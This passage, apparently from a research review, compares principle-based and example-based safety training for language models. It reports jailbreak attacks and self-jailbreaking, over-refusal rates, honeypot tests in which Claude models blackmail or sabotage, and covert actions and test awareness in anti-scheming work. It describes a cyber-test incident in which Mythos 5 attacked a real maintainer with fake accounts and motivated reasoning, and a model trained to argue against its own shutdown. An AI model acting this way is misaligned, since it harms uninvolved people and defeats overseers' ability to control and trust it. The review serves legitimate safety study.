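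This result counts against the idea that training on reasons generalizes better than any training on examples. The two better methods used no stated principle, and their training did not target persuasion specifically. Their resistance may have come with more refusals of harmless requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that latent adversarial training roughly doubled over-refusal on Llama-3 8B, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the methods' over-refusal rates.

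They attribute the weakness to the narrow content of their guidelines, and a further test with PAIR gives this some support. Most of the successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they prefaced each request with a one-sentence guideline telling the model to stay alert to harm even in virtual situations. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% against the guided 8B model and from 58% to 4% against the guided 70B model. The guideline barely helped the refusal-trained models. PAIR's success rate stayed at 96% against the 8B version and fell from 94% to 84% against the 70B version.

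Unlike refusal training, guided training had apparently taught the models to apply a new rule. This helps a developer who has just found an attack and wants to respond without retraining. But the researchers wrote the guideline after reading the attacks that had worked, so PAIR no longer counts as unseen in this test. The guideline might also make a model refuse harmless fiction, which they did not measure.

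### Detailed rules and worked cases

If the guidelines were too thin, a more detailed specification should do better. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* with two 8B models, Llama-3 Instruct and a reasoning model called Deepthought. They wrote specifications for 12 categories of harm and had the models reason about them, following OpenAI's deliberative alignment. For comparison, they replaced the detailed specifications with a short general rule and a few worked cases.

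In their example of where rules fall short, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would lead a model to refuse, whereas a case can show that it matters whether the target is a controlled teaching site and whether someone could easily reuse the code against a real site.

They fine-tuned copies of both models on responses to the same 500 harmful requests. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of PAIR and a persuasion attack based on misrepresentation after this fine-tuning.

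| Training | Llama, PAIR | Llama, persuasion | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Bare refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Bare refusals beat reasoning from detailed rules in all four comparisons and reasoning from cases in three. The difference was very large on Deepthought. Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

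Over-refusal explains some of the difference. The training data had no harmless requests, and the copies trained on bare refusals became much less helpful on XSTest's safe questions. The quality of the reasoning also matters. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for Wang and colleagues, while the 8B models in Jin and colleagues' study wrote their own. Jin and colleagues found flawed reasoning in the case-based data, some of which ended by complying with a harmful request. PAIR and persuasion were also among the attacks that guided reasoning worked least well against in the earlier study. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the second shows that training on written reasoning does not always protect a model better than training on bare refusals.

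Cases did better than detailed rules in every column and on XSTest. Both versions wrote out reasoning before answering, so this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the content of the principle. It suggests that a long list of rules can be worse than a short rule with examples of its use. Jin and colleagues think a detailed list makes a model focus on the listed harms at the expense of others. Flann and Dietterich's programs had also done better when they explained several examples and looked for what the explanations had in common.

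Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, had opposite effects on different models. When Llama-3 8B had to reason about the detailed rules before answering, the success rate of PAIR attacks rose from 44.4% to 78.3% and that of persuasion attacks from 19.4% to 62.3%. For Deepthought, both rates fell by more than 20 points. A rule seems to help only a model that can reason with it competently, and reasoning about rules may make an ordinary chat model's answers worse.

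Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve on the case-based version. In simplified form, the reward for a response to a harmful request was

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the model complies}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses without reasoning}\\ 1 & \text{if it refuses after reasoning}\end{cases}$$

On Llama, this training cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 20.4% and that of persuasion attacks from 12.2% to 8.1%, and the model answered slightly more of XSTest's safe questions than before any safety training. On Deepthought, PAIR still succeeded 76.2% of the time, far more often than after training on bare refusals. The reward checks only that some reasoning is present, because the researchers found that reasoning that led to a refusal was usually sound. They did not run the same reinforcement learning with detailed rules, so the improvement could come from the learning method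 more than from the cases.

### When reasoning leads to an excuse

Reasoning can also weaken a refusal that a model would otherwise have given. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics or code. Harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time afterwards.

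The models often identified a request as harmful, then made up a reason to help with it. One concluded that a person asking how to steal customers' card details was probably a security professional testing defences. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had correctly reasoned that the request was harmful or illegal. This matches the failure in Wang and colleagues' ablation, where a model could judge a request correctly and still answer it.

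Training a 7B model on 1,000 reasoning problems weakened its refusals, but Yong and Bach reversed most of this damage by adding 50 safety examples with reasoning based on AI companies' usage policies. The success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. None of the 50 examples contained a jailbreak, but the success rate also fell from 88.6% to 16.8% for attacks that put the request in the past tense, and from 92.1% to 14.6% for attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. This is good evidence that training on reasoned refusals of plain requests also protects against several unseen attacks. It doesn't show that the reasons were necessary, because Yong and Bach did not test 50 refusals without reasons.

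The results were weaker on WildJailbreak, a collection with thousands of jailbreak tactics, where attacks still succeeded 19.7% of the time, and 24.6% of the time against a Llama model with the same training. More of the same data would probably not solve the problem, since attacks still succeeded 21.4% of the time against a model trained on the full set of 1,000 safety examples. The lowest rate in the comparison, 11.3%, came from RECAP, a method that trains models on flawed reasoning. Yong and Bach conclude that training data for safety reasoning needs adversarial material as well as plain harmful requests.

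After the repair, the model still tried to justify helping in about 37% of its safe responses, but refused anyway. Measurements of its internal activity showed that it had become less inclined to comply in general. So the 50 examples may have worked more by making bad reasoning less likely to change the answer than by teaching the model to reason correctly about policy.

### Traces of the original model

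Most small open models learn safety reasoning by distillation, in which a student model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger teacher model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tested distillation with seven teachers and six students of up to 14 billion parameters. Stronger teachers gave safer responses, but their students were not reliably safer.

When a student gave an unsafe response, its internal state was unusually close to that of the same model before the safety training. The researchers used this to choose among eight sampled responses. If $h_{\text{new}}(r)$ and $h_{\text{old}}(r)$ are the activations of the trained and original models at the end of response $r$, the rule is

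$$r^*=\arg\min_r\ \cos\big(h_{\text{new}}(r),\,h_{\text{old}}(r)\big)$$

Choosing the response least like the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35% in relative terms on three test sets, with some loss of accuracy on general tasks. The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning. So a student model can learn to write in the style of safety reasoning while its earlier habits still determine some of its answers. This selection rule made almost no difference to models with ordinary instruction tuning, which suggests that training on reasoning caused or worsened this inconsistency.

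Distillation did help against attackers who adjust to the model's replies. The success rate of PAIR, one such attack, fell from 68% to 18% on a 7B student and from 88% to 68% on a 1B student. But these figures compare each student with the same model before distillation, so they don't show that training on refusals with reasoning protected the models better than training on bare refusals to the same requests would have.

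### Deciding before reasoning

If a model often recognises harm but then reasons its way to complying, one remedy is to have it decide before it reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that several reasoning models were much safer with written reasoning switched off. They therefore trained models to make the decision that a safe model, such as the same model without reasoning, would make.

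A small classifier first learns which requests the safe model refuses. During training, the reasoning model has to predict the classifier's output from its own activations on the request, before it has written anything. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason normally about harmless ones. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises it when its activations do not reveal the right decision. The classifier is not part of the finished model.

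The method is a form of example training, yet it did better than SafeChain and R2D, two methods that train on safety reasoning. Across six models, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 51% to 64% of the time before training and 14% to 25% afterwards. The rates were 37% to 48% with SafeChain and 33% to 65% with R2D. Models trained with R2D also refused at least 37% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 7% to 14% for the new method.

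These figures don't show that immediate refusals generalize better to unseen attacks, because the training set had about 5,000 harmful requests in varied adversarial styles. WildJailbreak was therefore less new to this model than to one trained only on plain requests. The ablation is more informative because it keeps the data fixed. Training lowered the attack success rate on one 7B model from 64.4% to 53.6% without the second term and to 18.8% with it. Training on adversarial requests with the right refusals thus did little unless it also shaped how the model represented the decision. The benefit required neither a written principle nor reasoning at answer time.

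### The rule and the time to think

The extra computation in written reasoning may help a model resist attacks regardless of what rule it has learned. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without adversarially training them for the tasks. Attack success fell across a variety of attacks, in many cases towards zero, but there were important exceptions.

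Each model's training was the same however long it thought, so the extra thinking time alone must have caused the improvement. Longer thinking could also explain some of the gains in other studies. But OpenAI had already trained the o1 models to reason about its policies, and the experiment doesn't show how much a model without such training would benefit from thinking longer.

Extra computation may also help least against the unseen attacks where it is most needed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and that already robust models gain the most. On this account, a model uses the extra computation to apply a specification, and adversarial training lets it do so on inputs that an attacker has altered. Principles and attack examples would then depend on each other, which fits Yong and Bach's call for adversarial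 data. The hypothesis concerns models that process images as well as text, so it may not fully apply to chat jailbreaks.

Longer reasoning doesn't always mean more deliberation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that a model's decision to refuse or comply rarely changed after the first 20% of its written reasoning. The reasoning often alternated between arguments for refusing and for complying, but in at least 85% of cases this had little or no effect on the response. Existing safety methods mostly pushed the reasoning towards refusal and made the models considerably less helpful on harmless requests. The finding that decisions rarely change late in the reasoning fits the evidence from Chen, Zhang and colleagues that much of the protection can come from a decision made before the reasoning starts.

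Separating the effect of a rule from the effect of thinking time requires comparing four versions of training, and the open-model studies cover three. Refusal training provides neither a rule nor thinking time, the reasoning steps in Wang and colleagues' ablation provide thinking time with almost no rule, and Jin and colleagues' detailed specifications provide both. None of these studies trained a model on the content of a rule and then had it answer immediately, which would show what the rule does without extra thinking. The three existing versions also come from different studies with different data, so their success rates can't simply be subtracted from one another.

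## Conduct in tempting situations after training on reasons

Training on reasons outperforms training on correct behaviour by the most in honeypot tests, which measure the model's own conduct rather than its resistance to a hostile user. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

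The researchers concluded that the safety training, which was nearly all chat, had given the model little guidance for acting alone with tools. They thought this a more likely explanation for the behaviour than some part of the training having rewarded it. They think a model without such guidance relies on what it learned from predicting text, which includes many stories about rogue AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

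### Correct conduct with and without reasons

The first remedy was to train on scenarios built like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the harmful option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, which totalled 30 million tokens, lowered its average misconduct rate across the three tests from 22% to 15%. This is a small improvement given the amount of training data and how closely it resembled the tests.

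The researchers then changed how they produced the responses. They added an instruction to the model's prompt while it wrote them, then deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model declined the harmful option in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on the new transcripts lowered misconduct to about 3%.

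Two published excerpts show the difference. In the original set, an AI assessing damaged ships could sabotage a rival system. It refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks, but it focuses mostly on the ships' safety. In the new set, an AI could alter performance data that will decide its future. It reasons that this would falsify records, agrees that the measure is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels.

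### Advice to people facing a dilemma

In the next data set, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It explains that the decision needs people who know the grid and are responsible for it, then suggests ways to respond faster under the current rule.

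Such conversations contain no tools and no temptation for the AI, yet training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, correct conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, conduct with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
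| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures. This matters more than the tie on the honeypot tests, because training on scenarios written to resemble a test can improve the score on that test without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such scenarios. The models may differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

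To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a user's request, revised it, and answered it after being instructed to follow the constitution. It then read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Skipping the revision of the requests raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite of the answers raised it to 19%, nearly as high as with no added training.

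This result makes it less clear that reasons are what help. The answers before the final rewrite were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, and they presumably contained reasons, but training on them barely helped. The rewrite either made the reasoning much better or changed something else in the answers that mattered.

### Documents about the constitution

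Advice and ethical reasoning show a model how to apply principles to particular cases. Kutasov and colleagues also taught the principles as background knowledge through synthetic documents. These included blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs. The documents did not target the blackmail scenario.

Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than the 22% in the table because it covers only the blackmail test and comes from models with much less training after the initial stage. In related runs, the rate kept falling as the set of documents grew to 350 million tokens.

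This experiment comes close to the comparison missing from the open-model studies. The models with and without document training were later trained on the same kind of general conversations, so differences in conversational training or practice at safety reasoning cannot explain the result. But the baseline model was given no other text in place of the documents. A better control would have been trained on the same amount of text about something else, or on stories that showed kind AIs without giving reasons for their conduct.

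The stories make that second control especially important. About 12,000 of them showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and many concerned ordinary exchanges with users. Adding them to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The narration gives a character's reasons for acting, as the researchers intended, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. If so, the model may be learning what AIs are usually like rather than the principles behind good conduct.

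There is some evidence that the models did more than memorise the constitution. Those that recalled its contents better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference, so a model can know the principles of its intended character without fully adopting them.

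To test whether later training would erase these gains, Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a smaller model reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The baseline had received only general training beforehand. The other three had also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had trained on high-quality conversations as well. The baseline improved, but the benefits of the documents and conversations persisted, and the researchers report that this earlier training combined well with reinforcement learning.

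### Unused tools

One of the improvements did not involve reasons. The researchers took chat environments in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, added tool descriptions to some of them, and made the surrounding instructions more varied. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never needed.

Conduct on the honeypot tests then improved slightly but significantly faster with training. During training, the model still had a human user and never had to act alone, so this is evidence that training on chat requests can carry over to a new setting if it is varied enough. Because the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

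A comparison of reasons and examples has to control for diversity. Advice about copyright disputes and power grids is more varied than thousands of scenarios in which an AI could cheat to reach its goal, and some of the advice data's advantage may come from that variety.

### Did the reasons cause the improvement?

The comparison between 15% and 3% is the most useful, because the scenarios and the correct action were similar in both data sets. A model trained only to copy the final action should have learned about the same from either set. Limiting every data set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

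However, the instruction used to generate the better responses also called for openness, honesty and deference to humans, any of which could change a response's tone or the alternative action the model chose. The original set also contained some reasons, as the example of the AI that assesses ships shows. The experiment therefore compares responses with more and better ethical reasoning to responses with less, rather than to examples without reasons.

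A useful control, like Ludan and colleagues' mismatched reasons, would keep the correct actions but pair them with ethical reasoning from unrelated scenarios. If misconduct still fell to 3%, the model would be responding to the presence of moral language and not to the argument.

The researchers also used these evaluations to choose between many variants of the training data. The test scenarios were not in the advice data, but repeated selection can still favour a data set that happens to suit these three tests. The wider assessment reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because it also covers a limited set of failures. Misconduct can take many forms, and in July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

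Anthropic developed the methods, the constitution and most of the tests, and ran the experiments on its own models. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the company published several that count against a simple account of training on reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues say that details of Anthropic's training may matter in ways they have not documented, and that other developers' models may respond differently.

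They consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow weakness, such as a specific jailbreak. They object to doing so for blackmail, which they see as one symptom of a much broader failure. Training on scenarios like the test could remove that symptom and make the rest of the failure harder to detect. Overall, they found that combining demonstrations of good behaviour with the principles behind it worked best.

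Unseen attacks are harder to fit into this scheme. Developers cannot train directly on a jailbreak they have not encountered, so they need the broad generalization that Kutasov and colleagues found for conduct. But the honeypot tests don't show whether that generalization would still work against an attacker looking for cases it doesn't cover.

### Deliberative alignment against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had already found that models behaved much better after training on written principles. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), they used deliberative alignment to teach the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini a specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test.

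The training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests comprised 26 out-of-distribution evaluations with more than 180 environments, a much broader set than Anthropic's three honeypots. Further red teaming still found misbehaviour, so the training did not eliminate covert actions.

The main difficulty is that the models often recognised the tests, mentioning in their written reasoning that someone might be evaluating their alignment. The researchers found that this awareness caused the models to take fewer covert actions, and that they took more when they were less aware of being tested. The researchers therefore could not rule out that test awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

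Training on a specification could plausibly make a model more aware that it is being tested. A model that learns to look for opportunities to deceive will detect them more often, and in a staged scenario the opportunity is a clue that the scenario is a test. The training could then improve conduct both by teaching the rule and by making tests easier to recognise, but only the first would help in ordinary use. Comparing rates before and after training can't separate these effects. It also can't show whether examples of the same honest behaviour, without the specification, would have worked as well.

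### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked several models to solve a cybersecurity challenge by retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, out of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

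In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people who use it. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

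AISI deliberately tested the models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree, though the behaviour was more severe than it had expected. These conditions explain how the model could reach the maintainer, but not why it attacked someone outside the task.

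### Judging an attack harmful and continuing

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run to find out why. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person, not part of the challenge. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the same situation.

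With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted both preparing a harmful action and carrying one out as continuing. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The drop from every run to 3 in 25 suggests that an explicit prohibition influenced the model far more than the facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. A model that had learned not to harm uninvolved people, and acted on that principle, would have needed only the facts. Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when asked, so the failure was in applying that judgement to its own actions.

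Part of the problem was that Mythos 5, while working, often claimed on weak grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it cited as evidence the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers collected 15 types of invalid argument, and all of those they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

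This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found, except that no user had made a harmful request. The model generated both the plan and the excuses for continuing with it.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The finding depends somewhat on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the difference between answers and conduct was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

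Training a model on Anthropic's advice data taught it to answer questions about other people's dilemmas and improved its conduct in its own. In the replays, however, good answers appeared alongside bad conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The honeypot tests present an obvious moral choice, whereas Mythos 5 had already spent a long time on a technical problem and had come to treat the attack as part of the solution. Success on one kind of test may therefore be weak evidence of success on the other.

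### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cyber challenges to test whether the incident was isolated. Each began with a record of failed attempts, and the model could try to get further by attacking someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

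| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
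| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show that a misconduct rate can reveal little about a model's principles. Neither model attempted to deliver an attack, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

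Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

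The effect of a model's suspicions on a test depends on what it suspects. If it believes the people it affects are simulated, it may see no harm in attacking them, and the test will then exaggerate how badly it would behave in ordinary use. If it believes researchers are testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. An attack would still have broken the limits of its task even if the target was not real.

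Test awareness has continued to rise. Anthropic checked its models' internal activity for signs that they thought an audit was a test and let this affect a choice. It found these signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Under Claude's constitution, the models should behave the same way whether or not they think they are being observed, so comparing their conduct with and without test awareness would also measure how well they had learned this principle.

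### How Anthropic trained Mythos 5

The incident may not be a failure of principle training, because it is not certain that Mythos 5 was trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 probably received some version of them too, but it came out in June, after their account, and Järviniemi and colleagues did not have detailed information about its training.

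If Anthropic did use these methods on Mythos 5, the incident would show that training on principles does not reliably prevent serious misconduct during long tasks. It would not show that training on examples works better, because nobody tested a version of Mythos 5 trained on examples alone. If Anthropic also used the methods on all five Claude models in the table, then whether a model received this training can't explain why the rate of attempted attacks ranged from 0% to 60%.

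Other parts of training may have worked against the principles. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that helped it complete a task, whether or not the evidence supported them, though they call their own evidence for this indirect. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and that developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

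## How to tell a learned principle from a surface cue

A model that has learned not to help people access networks without the owners' permission can score the same on an ordinary test as one that refuses any message containing the word "hack". To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where they would respond differently. Six kinds of test can supply such cases, though each can give misleading results.

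### Separate the features that coincided in training

When two features always occur together in training, a test that presents one without the other can show which one the model learned. A model that learned the principle responds to the feature that makes a request harmful, while a model that learned the surface cue responds to the cue. Lampinen and colleagues used this method to find out which feature their odd-one-out agents had learned.

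Liu and colleagues tested whether refusals depend on the hidden formatting markers around a user's message. Removing the markers should not affect refusals. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, a 7B reasoning model blocked 99.0% of attacks on one test set with the markers and 77.7% without them.

Such a drop doesn't always come from the safety training. On the same test set, Qwen3-4B lost 28 points without the markers before this training and 17 points after it, so researchers need to measure the drop at both stages. The test also covers only cues that someone has thought of. When Liu and colleagues trained a model not to rely on sensitive words, it temporarily relied more on the markers.

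Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that every training question in a set of synthetic school mathematics problems asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. Small models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need for the answer. Earlier researchers had taken this as evidence of planning, but a model could produce the same working by always calculating to the end of the chain.

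The researchers kept each problem's text but changed the question to ask for a different quantity. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of those steps were part of the solution to the original question. More than 90% of correct answers still had no unnecessary steps, so this result weakens the case for planning but does not refute it.

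### Change the stated principle and keep the examples

Suppose two copies of a model train on the same examples of refusing to help people break into their neighbours' wifi. One copy is also taught to refuse because the owner hasn't consented, and the other because an assistant should never help anyone break into any network. A user then asks for help testing a network with the owner's written permission. If the copies learned the stated principles, the first should help and the second should refuse, but if they learned only from the examples, they should respond alike.

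An experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, comes close to this design. They trained a small model on advice about food, pest control and other subjects that involve animals. In one version, the reasons for the advice concerned animal suffering. Another version gave the same advice but replaced most of those reasons with ordinary practical ones. On 200 new prompts, the model trained on the first version showed more concern for animals. It didn't bring up animals when someone asked for help with a software project.

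A model may copy the vocabulary of a principle without changing its decisions. The judge in this experiment scored how much concern each response expressed, so a model could raise its score just by mentioning suffering more often. A better measure is whether the model's recommended action changes.

A positive result also doesn't mean the model learned a good principle. In a parallel experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on reasons to preserve itself, and it argued more strongly against being shut down or replaced. As a simulated help-desk assistant, it recommended keeping itself available during an account migration because of its accumulated experience.

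### Replace the reasons with shuffled or irrelevant text

To test whether the content of the reasons matters, researchers can shuffle them so that each request is paired with a reason written for a different one. If the content matters, training on shuffled reasons should help much less. If the benefit comes from longer responses or extra computation, shuffled reasons should work about as well as the right ones.

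De la Fuente and Conmy found that even a neutral sentence can have a large effect. They trained a model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then tested whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift advice.

| Sentence added to the training responses | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A remark that the question belongs to a larger set | 62.5% |
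| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The neutral remark produced more than 60% of the total gain, and the researchers cannot explain why. Other neutral sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 44.5%, so an experiment with only one kind of neutral sentence could be misleading.

Results on reasoning tasks conflict. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems paired with the working for unrelated problems. These models answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, compared with 100% for models trained on correct working and 88% for models trained on answers alone. On problems longer than any in training, the models trained on unrelated working answered about 17% correctly, while those trained on correct working answered 58% to 83%. Testing only on familiar problems would have greatly understated the value of correct working.

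In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models to plan routes through mazes. Models trained on search records from unrelated mazes found a valid route 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for models trained on the correct records and 10.0% for those trained on routes alone. On most unfamiliar kinds of maze, the models trained on unrelated records also matched or outperformed those trained on correct ones. The researchers think consistent records matter more than correct ones.

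Errors in training data may matter even less when a model already knows the subject. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that training only on solutions with wrong final answers lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points. A large chatbot that already knows a lot about harm might likewise learn from written reasons mainly how safety reasoning is laid out.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) compares safety training on detailed reasoning with training on a fixed form that checks a request against eight categories of harm. Averaged over four models and three tests (plain requests, persuasion and PAIR), attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on detailed reasoning and 4.2% after training on the form. The rate was 31.5% after training on bare refusals, though they worked best on one model.

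Rich reasoning therefore wasn't necessary, but the form still included a relevant judgement about harm, so this comparison doesn't replace a test with shuffled reasons. Content did matter in another comparison. Some training responses rejected the harmful request but hesitated over a role the jailbreak had asked the model to play. When the researchers removed these along with other flawed responses, attack success fell from 45% to 21%. Removing only the other flawed responses made no difference.

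Training a model on shuffled reasons can do harm, as it did in experiments by Alexis Ross and colleagues, perhaps by teaching the model that its reasons and answers are unrelated. Comparing correct reasons only with shuffled ones would then exaggerate the value of correct reasons, so a fair test also needs a comparison with neutral text.

### Amend the rule

If the rule is amended, a model that applies it should change its decisions only in the cases the amendment covers. A model that relies on a surface cue may change nothing, or may change its response to everything that resembles the subject of the amendment.

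*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, shows how to build such cases. It labels 759 questions by whether an amendment changed the relevant rule or only its wording, and gives models either the law in force for the question or the current text. Using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points when the rule had changed and by 0.00 when only the wording had, however extensive the rewording. We would expect this result from models that follow the content of a rule.

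*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) found that when models judged whether cases complied with regulations, deleting the rule, reversing it or replacing it with one from another field rarely changed the verdict. General-purpose models were about as accurate without the rule as with it, so their accuracy was not evidence that they had used it. Reversing the rule is a more informative test than deleting it, because a model that already knows the rule should reach the same verdict when it is deleted.

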